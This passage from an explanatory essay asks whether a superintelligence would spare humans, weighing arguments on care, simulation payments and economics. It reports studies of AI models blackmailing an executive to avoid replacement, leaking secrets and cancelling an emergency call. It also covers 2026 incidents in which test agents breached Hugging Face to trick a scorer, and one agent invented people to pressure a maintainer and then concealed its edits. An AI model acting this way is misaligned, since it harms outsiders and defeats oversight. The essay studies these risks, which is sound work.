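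Yudkowsky made a more general version of this argument in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagined a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. Such a mind might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated forever. The example shows how leaving out one small part of a value can ruin the result. But the essay was about what would make the whole future worthwhile, so it doesn't show that an AI needs a complete set of human values just to avoid killing people.

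Very slight care is especially likely to go wrong in this way, because an AI could satisfy it using very few resources. Greenblatt thinks that keeping Earth intact would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled. He guesses that keeping people only as "uploads", meaning minds copied from their brains and run on computers, might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. Storing a copy without ever running it would take even less. To work out how much computing an AI would give up by keeping people in bodies, one commenter assumed that each person needs about 8 tonnes of matter to live in minimal comfort. He calculated that the best possible computer made from that matter could do as much in one second as all the world's present computers would do in 3 billion years.

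Christiano replies that most people who want to help someone don't ignore what that person wants. If humans met a weaker species and found that it hated their way of helping, they would try something else. They wouldn't need a perfect theory of the creatures' interests to know not to murder them. An AI with even a little of this concern could ask people whether they wanted to live in their bodies or in a file, and most would have a clear answer.

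Soares thinks that concern for what people want is much harder to pin down than Christiano suggests. For example, it is unclear whether an AI satisfying a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up, and an AI that granted adults' wishes might harm all but the most careful of them. These problems are good reasons to doubt that a slightly kind AI would give people good lives, but weaker reasons to expect it to kill them, since almost everyone would object in advance to being killed. Soares moved slightly towards this view during the exchange, and said he now gave more weight to AIs that keep existing humans alive but warp them.

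### Could somebody else pay?

An AI that didn't care about people at all might still leave them alone if someone who did care paid it to. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of this the most plausible story in which humans go on living. In their version, the AI keeps records of the people it has killed and sells a copy to aliens it meets far out in space. The aliens then run the copied humans in a kind of zoo, where the humans can debate whether everyone really died.

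Matolcsi hopes for a better outcome, and wants humans to reward AIs for sparing people. His idea, versions of which go back at least to 2007, is that some human civilisations will build a superintelligence that does what they want, then settle much of the universe. They could then run a great many simulations of worlds like ours, realistic enough that a newly powerful AI inside one couldn't tell it from reality. If the AI takes over its simulated world but spares the people in it, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms them, it gets at most a computer to run on.

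An AI that took over the real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Call the probability of that p, and suppose that sparing people costs the AI one planet if its world is real. It gains on average by sparing them if:

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. The plan requires the AI to change its own code so that it can never harm people, and to do so before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. Once it has made this change, it can conquer the rest of the universe.

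A month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, so ten planets would not make up for it. Matolcsi accepts this and would offer much more. He thinks enough people care about their friends and families to contribute a ten-millionth of a successful civilisation's resources.

Soares had argued against hopes of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), responding to people who believed that an AI following "logical decision theory" would leave humanity a few stars. Such an AI chooses as if it were deciding for every copy or accurate prediction of itself, which lets it make deals with parties it will never meet. Soares replied that it isn't friendly and gives something up only when it expects to get more in return. He also saw no particular reason why simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans. Matolcsi replies that he would reward such an AI,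 and that he published his plan partly so that a future AI could read it.

In later comments, Soares questioned whether the successful humans would have enough resources for it. He was thinking of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which history splits into branches and every possible outcome happens in some of them. Suppose our branch is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success. The branches that succeed have 1/2⁷⁵ of the total weight, or about one part in 4 × 10²². Ord estimates that there are between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars within reach. Even if the survivors gave up all of theirs, they could secure at most two or three stars for the branches that failed.

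Matolcsi answers that the successful humans could come from any civilisation similar enough to ours, not only from branches that split off today. This includes civilisations whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, some of which may have had much better chances. This is a reasonable answer to the calculation, but it replaces one unknown probability with another.

Soares also doubts that anyone would devote so many resources to us when there are so many other things to want. Matolcsi seems to have the better argument here, since only a small minority of a vast civilisation would need to contribute. But he admits his plan could fail in other ways. The AI might not take simulations seriously, or it might think simulators with other wishes were just as likely. It might also kill billions of people during the takeover, because a better chance of winning a universe would be worth more to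 it than ten planets.

If the plan worked, the survival claim would be false as it stands, because an AI that didn't care about people would keep them alive for the payment, much as the farmer keeps his cows for their milk. But somebody would still have to care enough about human survival to pay for it, so the plan only moves the need for care from the AI to the buyer. The buyer would also decide what the AI had to deliver. Matolcsi would pay two planets for people who live on only as uploads and ten for people left free on Earth, while a curious alien might prefer that they be kept frozen.

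Matolcsi's buyers can exist only if some human civilisation has built a superintelligence that does what people want, either because it cares about people or because it obeys people who do. If every human civilisation failed at this, any buyers would have to be aliens.

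## Do present AI systems act as if people matter?

Christiano and Greenblatt had to guess how much a future AI would care about people, but researchers can at least study the AIs that already exist. Most are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text before their developers train them to be helpful and harmless assistants. If you ask one whether human lives matter, it will probably say yes, but that is weak evidence because its developers trained it to give answers like that. Researchers have therefore looked at which outcome models choose when forced to pick between two, and at what they do when somebody's interests stand in the way of a goal.

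### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put pairs of outcomes to 23 models and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would explain the answers. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then:

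P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model chooses x half the time.

Such scores might not have fit. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea has no consistent ranking of drinks. The largest models contradicted themselves this way less than 1% of the time, so their answers were far from random.

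To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people and the country, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. The model ranks two groups of people equally when their utilities are equal, which gives an exchange rate between lives in different countries. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. It also assigned higher utility to its own well-being than to that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

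A model indifferent to human lives would have a flat curve, with *a* equal to zero, and there would be no exchange rate to calculate, so unequal weights don't show indifference. The shape of the curve is arguably more worrying than the ratio between countries. Because it is logarithmic, each extra life adds less than the one before. Taken literally, it implies that losing a billion people out of eight billion would matter about a fifth as much as losing one person out of two. This extrapolates the curve much too far to be a prediction, and people's answers in surveys also rise far more slowly than the number of lives at stake. But a model that really valued lives this way would do a poor job of protecting large populations.

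### Do these choices predict anything?

Some models' choices depend on the order of the options. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers from models' choices what they would pay for, found that the small model Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. Swapping the order also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent, so this bias probably doesn't explain the ten-to-one ratio.

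The type of question may matter too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that no single set of dollar values could account for a model's answers to several types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The models were estimating what another person would want, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but it is a reason to distrust an exact exchange rate that comes from only one type of question.

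A more serious doubt is whether the choices have anything to do with how models behave. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, began by repeating the forced-choice method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted rankings predicted about 94% of the choices held back for checking, so the finding of consistent rankings holds up in newer models. But the seven did not include GPT-4o, so its ten-to-one ratio remains a result about one older model.

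Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a certain number of people of one nationality. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of AI judges, who didn't know what was at stake, compared work written for a high-ranked outcome with work written for a low-ranked one. They preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have tried harder, because when the prompt stressed the importance of performing well, their work won 76.8% of the time.

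This is good evidence that models don't work harder for causes they rank highly in a questionnaire. It is weaker evidence that they don't value anything, since a conscientious translator who prefers one charity to another would do equally good work for both. The models also wrote worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, and the judges preferred that work to work with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop in quality may show only that the training worked.

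### When a person stands in the way

In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of what 16 leading models would do when their goals conflicted with someone's interests. The law professor Peter Salib describes these "agentic misalignment" tests in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025). Each model worked as an email agent for a fictional company, usually with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. It learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle planned to wipe and replace it that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair. In some versions, the emails also showed that colleagues had tried and failed to change Kyle's mind.

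In one test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive named Kyle in 96% of runs. The lowest rate among five leading models from five companies was 79%. In another test, the company had changed direction, and a competitor asked the model for confidential plans that would serve the model's original goal. The model faced no threat of replacement, and the researchers made clear that it would gain nothing for itself by leaking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked the plans in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, but several other models did so in 99% or 100%.

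In the most extreme test, Kyle was trapped in a server room and running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

In control versions of the blackmail and leaking tests, which had no threat of replacement, the models did nothing wrong except for one leak in a hundred runs by Llama 4 Maverick. So their misconduct in the other versions was not random. No one had told them to pursue their goals at all costs, either. Salib reports high rates of misconduct even in versions that gave the model no goal and told it that its replacement would share its aims.

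Still, the researchers built these scenarios so that a model had few options besides harming someone or accepting defeat. The programmer Simon Willison called the server-room scenario "particularly contrived". It also provides little evidence about the slight care that Christiano hopes would be enough when sparing people requires almost no sacrifice, because saving Kyle would mean giving up everything the model was working for. A model could give his life considerable weight and still cancel the alert. In one run DeepSeek-R1 wrote that stopping the alert was "severe", then stopped it to prevent the wipe, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its actions.

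The leaking test is more revealing because the model itself was in no danger. Many models leaked company information just to advance an assigned goal.

### How later models learned to pass

Later Claude models do much better. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test and never blackmails. When other researchers reran the blackmail and leaking scenarios, none of the 48 runs ended in the harmful action (*Narration-of-Thought*, 2026). That is encouraging, but 48 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The scenarios had also been public for a year by then, and the researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less public ones.

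Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain how Anthropic reduced its models' misconduct in tests. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

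They then tried examples in which the AI faced no temptation itself but gave thoughtful advice to a person who described an ethical dilemma. These conversations worked as well as the test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice was crucial. When they skipped the step in which Claude revised its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate rose to 19%.

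Two of the models with excellent scores, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had trained on situations resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Sonnet 4.5 had learned to pass this test without becoming equally trustworthy elsewhere.

### Harm to outsiders as a by-product

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face and gained access to private records and code.

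Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to find out why. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had been struggling with tasks that turned out to be impossible. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason. An AI classified the reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They could have received full marks by submitting answers they already had.

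The report shows no sign that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Like Hawking's dam builder, they were pursuing another goal. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the attack either, since many of them wrote that it was outside their task and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so.

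A few agents did hold back. One refused to join the attack, and another avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. A third blocked a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation. These choices look more like respect for boundaries than concern for the welfare of anyone at Hugging Face, though the two are hard to tell apart from a few lines of reasoning.

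The agents were much more considerate towards each other. They shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some ruined their own chances of success to run experiments that might help the rest. One described such a sacrifice as "altruistic". So these systems could act to benefit others, but they usually did so for other agents rather than for the people whose computers they were breaking into. OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which might explain the difference. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so they may not be typical.

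Later that month, an agent pressured a real person during a hacking challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, identifies 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

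Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI says the deception was a by-product of trying to complete the task. Errors in some prompts had led agents to believe that they could not succeed without exceeding the limits of the task, but some agents misbehaved even with proper instructions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that protect ordinary users, so 10 runs in 122 is not an estimate of how often such behaviour would occur in normal use.

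### Would a more capable system behave the same way?

Test results can mislead if models recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic's researchers prompted models to consider whether they were in a test, the ones that suspected a fake scenario blackmailed, leaked information and killed less often. Models may therefore behave worse when they think the situation is real. But a test can also make models look worse than they are. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the 96% figure partly measures how fictional AIs behave, although a model that acts out a story with real tools could still do damage.

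The July incidents are less open to this objection because the victims were real. The Hugging Face agents knew they were attacking a real company's systems. AISI can't yet say how far Mythos 5 understood that the maintainer was a real person. If it thought he was fictional, it might not deceive someone it knew was real, but an AI that can't tell real people from fictional ones is still dangerous.

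A model can behave badly and still give people some weight, just as people who care about others sometimes cheat when a deadline is close. But the incidents show that any concern these agents had for outsiders was often too weak, or arose too late, to stop them from pursuing a test score. That is a small gain for which to abandon someone's interests, and it counts against assuming that a more capable system would automatically protect people whenever doing so required little sacrifice.

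Good conduct is just as hard to interpret. A model that refuses to blackmail Kyle may give weight to his welfare, or it may have learned to refuse requests that look like blackmail. Either disposition could come from training, and care learned that way would still be care, just as a woman who learned kindness to dogs from her parents still cares about her dog. A narrow habit would fail in unfamiliar situations where care would not, so the results from training on advice about dilemmas are more encouraging than perfect scores on the blackmail test. They suggest that training can produce good behaviour well beyond the examples, although even a broad habit may have gaps that nobody has found.

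The evidence from larger models is also mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that they were generally more averse to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, but also more opposed to having their own values changed. Both results come from forced choices, and Zhou and Ackerman showed that the preferences models express in such choices may have little influence on their behaviour. Developers could also train a future system quite differently from these models.

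Nobody has observed an AI that humans could not stop, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. In July, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, and a suspicious maintainer rejected the malicious code. A superintelligence might face no such obstacles, and researchers can't safely give one real power over humanity to see what it does. They can only simulate that situation, and a superintelligence would be better than any present model at recognising the simulation.

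## Could being useful protect humans from an AI that does not care?

A farmer with no affection for his cows still feeds them because he wants their milk. A superintelligence might likewise keep people alive for the work they could do. It would presumably be better than people at every kind of work, but under the principle of comparative advantage, which economists have known since the early nineteenth century, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them does everything better.

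### What comparative advantage guarantees

Yudkowsky illustrates the principle in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries, which take different amounts of time to make the same food:

| | 10 hotdogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours (18 for hotdogs and 8 for buns) and Sylvania needs 50 (30 for hotdogs and 20 for buns). If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Both countries still get 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, but Freedonia works one hour less and Sylvania works five hours less.

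The trade works because the two countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hotdog. In the time Freedonia takes to make one hotdog, it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Any exchange rate between those figures benefits both countries, and here they settle on 2 buns per hotdog.

Yudkowsky points out that this arithmetic assumes everyone's labour simply goes on existing. In reality workers have to eat, and they live on land that somebody else might want. Suppose that a Sylvanian works ten hours a day and makes 10 hotdogs. To make those itself, Freedonia would have to give up 22.5 buns, so that is the most her day's work is worth to it. Suppose also that she needs 12 buns a day to stay alive, and that Freedonia could seize her field and get the equivalent of x buns a day from it. If Freedonia killed her, it would lose work worth 22.5 buns, save the 12 she eats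 and gain x. Even if it paid her only her food, it would do better to keep her alive only if:

22.5 − 12 > x

Once the field is worth more than 10.5 buns a day to Freedonia, trade no longer protects her. This can happen even if she stays just as good at making hotdogs, because Freedonia only has to find a better use for her field. The threshold would be higher if Freedonia had to fight for the land, but people might not be able to put up much of a fight against a superintelligence.

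If Freedonia respected her property, she could refuse any bad trade and live as she did before. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that trade won't leave people worse off than they would be without it, provided they keep what they lived on before.

### How much could human work be worth?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may someday do every task better than people, but thinks most people might still have well-paid jobs. He imagines a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because typing would take time away from much more valuable deals.

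For an AI, the equivalent of the man's time is computing power, or compute. In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by doing an hour's work as a doctor, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The human gets the doctor's job, even though the AI is five times as productive at it, because the compute produces more value in electrical engineering.

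This works only while compute is scarce. If someone could supply the same amount again for $100, the AI would do both jobs. Smith replies that abundant AI would make society richer, and a richer society would find still more valuable uses for AI. But companies would keep adding compute as long as its least valuable use earned more than the compute cost to supply. The price of compute would then settle near that cost, however valuable its best uses were.

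Compute is still scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at once using the most advanced models, far fewer than there are human workers. But the same chips could run billions of agents using cheaper models, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

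The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what would happen to wages if compute became abundant. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. In his model, wages eventually have an upper limit:

wage ≤ A × C

A worker's pay is limited to C × A, where C is the amount of compute needed to do the job and A is the value that one more unit of compute would produce. If the compute that could do a bookkeeper's daily work rents for $40, nobody needs to pay her more than $40 a day. The limit also applies to jobs that AI leaves to people, because someone would automate those jobs if they paid more.

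The economy keeps growing with the supply of compute, but the limit on wages doesn't, so the share of income going to workers shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second, compared with 10¹⁸ at most for a human brain. At that point, 8 billion people together could earn at most about one part in 10²⁶ of the world's income.

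Even a tiny share of an enormous economy might provide a comfortable living. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, and total output would rise. An efficient economy would already have made that change. This fallback has the same weakness as the Sylvanian's field. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for some other scarce resource. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that people would gain as the owners of whatever stayed scarce. However, an AI that had taken over might not recognise their ownership.

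In *Discussion* (2025), a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian argue that workers are much less certain to benefit. Restrepo compares a world without automation to one with complete automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. The owners of AI companies might also gain so much political power that workers no longer receive the full value of their work.

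Even if workers did receive it, this would do little to protect them. Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is much larger, it makes both goods, and its own production costs set the price. If Freedonia were that large, a hotdog would sell for about 2.25 buns. That is the best price Sylvania could get, but Freedonia would gain almost nothing from the trade, so it would lose almost nothing by ending the trade and taking the land.

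### What decides between subsistence and less?

People can live on their wages only if A × C is more than the price of the food, shelter and energy they need. Improvements in AI can lower the wage by reducing the compute needed to do a job, and competition for land and energy can raise the price of these necessities. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that the wage could fall below that price, partly because engineers can keep making AIs more efficient but nobody can redesign human brains to run on less food.

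Being useful may not protect humans if the land that feeds them is worth more for generating electricity. Crops typically store 1% or less of the year's sunlight in a form people can eat, while solar panels turn about 20% of it into electricity. A field that provides one person's 100 watts of food energy could therefore supply at least 2,000 watts of electricity. If a machine could do that person's work on less power than that, and were cheap to build, the field would be worth more under solar panels. AIs would probably use up deserts and other empty land first, so farmland would be at risk only if their demand for energy kept growing.

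Smith also thinks energy is the main danger. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added that people had missed how conditional his argument was. Only AI needs compute, but humans need energy too, and the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford food. He notes that growing crops for sale probably worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s, because markets sent local resources to richer people far away. He takes some comfort in how hard chips are to make. The cost of a chip factory has doubled roughly every four years, so factories may limit the growth of AI before energy does.

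If they don't, Smith expects governments to tax AI or limit how much energy it uses before people starve. That is plausible while governments have power over AI, but people would then be relying on governments that wanted them to live, as well as on the value of their work. Smith assumes throughout that humans own the AIs, and one of his worries is that AIs might come to own themselves. So his essay gives little reason to think people would be safe from a superintelligence that no government could control.

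High wages during the transition would not mean lasting safety. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which machines take over increasingly complex tasks. The scarcity of human labour can keep wages high while some tasks still need people, but wages can collapse even before machines can do every task.

An AI without robots would need people for longer, for example to maintain power stations. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than computers for decades at many visual tasks computers can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. That estimate is about ordinary companies using today's technology, and a superintelligence might build robots much faster. Until it had them, its need for workers would protect people, but only as many as it needed.

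### Why wanting art or company would not be enough

An AI might want something from people other than labour. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI that liked simplifying things would love humans because they are so good at it. Elon Musk's company xAI has hoped to keep people safe by building an AI that cares as much as possible about truth and curiosity, since humans produce truths and are interesting.

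In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer these hopes by imagining an AI that loves symmetry. Humans would provide some, since their bodies are fairly symmetrical and they make a lot of car wheels. But the AI could get more by rearranging the atoms in their bodies into more symmetrical objects, or by building factories that make wheels faster.

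Providing art, truth or novelty might not protect humans either, because an AI might get these with fewer resources elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares humans trading for sunlight to selling the billionaire Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault wants a cookie, he won't pay $77 if he can get one for less. An AI that wanted new paintings would have reason to keep human painters only if they were a better use of resources than any painting machine it could build, counting their food and the other uses of their land. An AI that wanted company could probably build a better companion than a human.

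Sport is one exception. Thompson and colleagues point out that it depends on human struggle, so it is hard to imagine replacing the athletes with machines. An AI might likewise value art because a human made it, and then no machine could supply a perfect substitute. But this would be a preference about humans themselves, like a stamp collector's preference for real stamps, and a general love of art would not by itself lead to it.

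Such a preference wouldn't necessarily protect the people alive today, either. Yudkowsky and Soares write that even if an AI's idea of symmetry required humans, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources. An AI that valued human paintings might keep only the best painters, or breed better ones. It would have no reason to let them choose their own partners, just as cattle breeders have no reason to let cattle choose theirs.

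### What happened to horses, chickens and enslaved people

Horses are the usual example of workers who lost their value. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960, after cars, trucks and tractors had replaced them. Horses were still better at pulling than at anything else, so they kept their comparative advantage, but their work no longer covered the cost of keeping them. According to Smith, their food had become cheaper, but the land for city stables and the time people spent looking after horses had become more valuable for other purposes.

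Many owners sent their horses to slaughter, and others stopped breeding them. The number of horses in the United States later recovered somewhat, mostly because people enjoy riding them, but this did not help the horses that had already been slaughtered.

There are more chickens than ever because people still have no cheaper way to produce eggs and chicken meat. Farmers slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most at about six weeks old. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that breeders have produced some chickens with breasts so large that they can't walk. Many laying hens live in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to produce eggs. The pressure to treat them better comes from people who care about chickens, not from the demand for eggs. Farm animals may not stay useful, either, since several companies are trying to make meat without them.

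Slavery shows that people can be useful and still have terrible lives. Slave traders brought roughly 390,000 Africans to mainland North America, and by 1860 nearly 4 million people were enslaved in the United States. Slaveholders had a strong financial interest in keeping this population alive and growing, which gave them reason to provide food and shelter, but nothing better. They also whipped people, raped them and sold children away from their parents.

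In the British Caribbean, the usefulness of enslaved people didn't even sustain their population. More than 2 million Africans arrived, but only about 670,000 enslaved people were alive when abolition took effect in 1834. Traders took some arrivals elsewhere, but many others died of disease and overwork. Sugar planters often found it cheaper to buy new captives than to keep the existing ones healthy or let them raise children. Each worker was valuable to the planter only up to the price of a replacement. Restrepo's limit on wages has the same form, and an AI's replacement for a human worker might be a robot.

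The Cherokee faced the danger that the Sylvanian farmer faces. Many of them farmed successfully and traded with white settlers in the American south-east, but the settlers wanted their land for cotton and gold. In 1838, soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to leave, and perhaps 4,000 died. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European colonisation of the Americas. The work of the people who lived there wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land. (The overall fall in Native American numbers is a poor test of this, because much of it was due to disease.)

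None of these cases closely matches that of humans living beside a superintelligence. Slaveholders and settlers depended on other people, some of whom objected to what they did. Enslaved people also resisted, and in Haiti they won. An AI that could build its own workers and soldiers would be less vulnerable to either kind of pressure.

### When states and companies no longer need people

Most people today are much better off than horses or enslaved workers, partly because they can vote, own property and choose their jobs. But these advantages may depend on people being useful. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. If AI removed that need, people could gradually lose their influence over society, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

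People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence that comes from being needed is at least as important, and easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. A café serves coffee because people want it and have earned the money to buy it. If AIs did the work, people would no longer earn wages that let them influence what companies produce.

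Governments depend on people in similar ways. They need taxpayers, so they have a reason to educate people. They also need people to staff the police and the army, and even a dictator can't be sure that his soldiers will fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. AI could provide the tax revenue, watch the population and replace the soldiers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one with faster and cheaper AIs, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its army may fear one that doesn't. Making each AI obey its owner would not solve the problem, because people as a whole could still lose control.

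In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AIs outbid them for land, energy and materials. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence. They think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction.

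Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by comparing AI to oil. Rentier states, which get most of their money from a natural resource, have less reason to invest in their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Drago and Laine expect the same of governments and companies that get their money from AI. They argue that a state with no use for educated workers would have no economic reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

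Oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

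So a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and Norwegians live very well. But Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers want above all to stay in power, and decide how much to spend on welfare according to the threats they face. If AI police and soldiers could put down any revolt, a ruler like Oman's might have less reason to be generous. Norway's generosity probably has more to do with democratic institutions that were well established before it found oil. No one knows whether such institutions would survive once governments no longer needed people.

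Drago and Laine attribute modern living standards only partly to people's usefulness. They also mention moral and political change since the Enlightenment, and growing wealth, which AI could increase. Governments already support many people who will never work again, such as pensioners, but pensioners can vote, and most voters expect to be old one day.

Another criticism concerns the assumption that AI will keep advancing steadily while people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. It is open to doubt because mass unemployment might provoke strikes, new laws or a revolution while companies still needed human workers to build data centres. People would then have a chance to stop the process, though they could miss it if wages stayed high until late in the transition.

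Comparing AI to oil has limits, because oil can't act. A reader in the forum discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* complained that the essays seemed to avoid the risk of extinction. The reply was that the essays were mainly for a different audience, and that catastrophic risks were enough to support their proposals. The proposals include protecting society against AI disasters, spreading control of AI widely and strengthening democracy. These measures might well help while people still control AI. But the rulers in Drago and Laine's rentier states are human and at least need food and breathable air, which a superintelligence that ruled for itself would not need.

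People could stop being useful and still be rich. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, agree that full automation would probably make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but expect most people to be much better off because of income from investments and other sources. Mechanize, the company that published the essay, has a commercial interest in automation. Still, retired people already live on such income without anyone needing their work, though they depend on somebody to enforce their claim to the money.

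## Could law, bargaining or respect for boundaries do the work of care?

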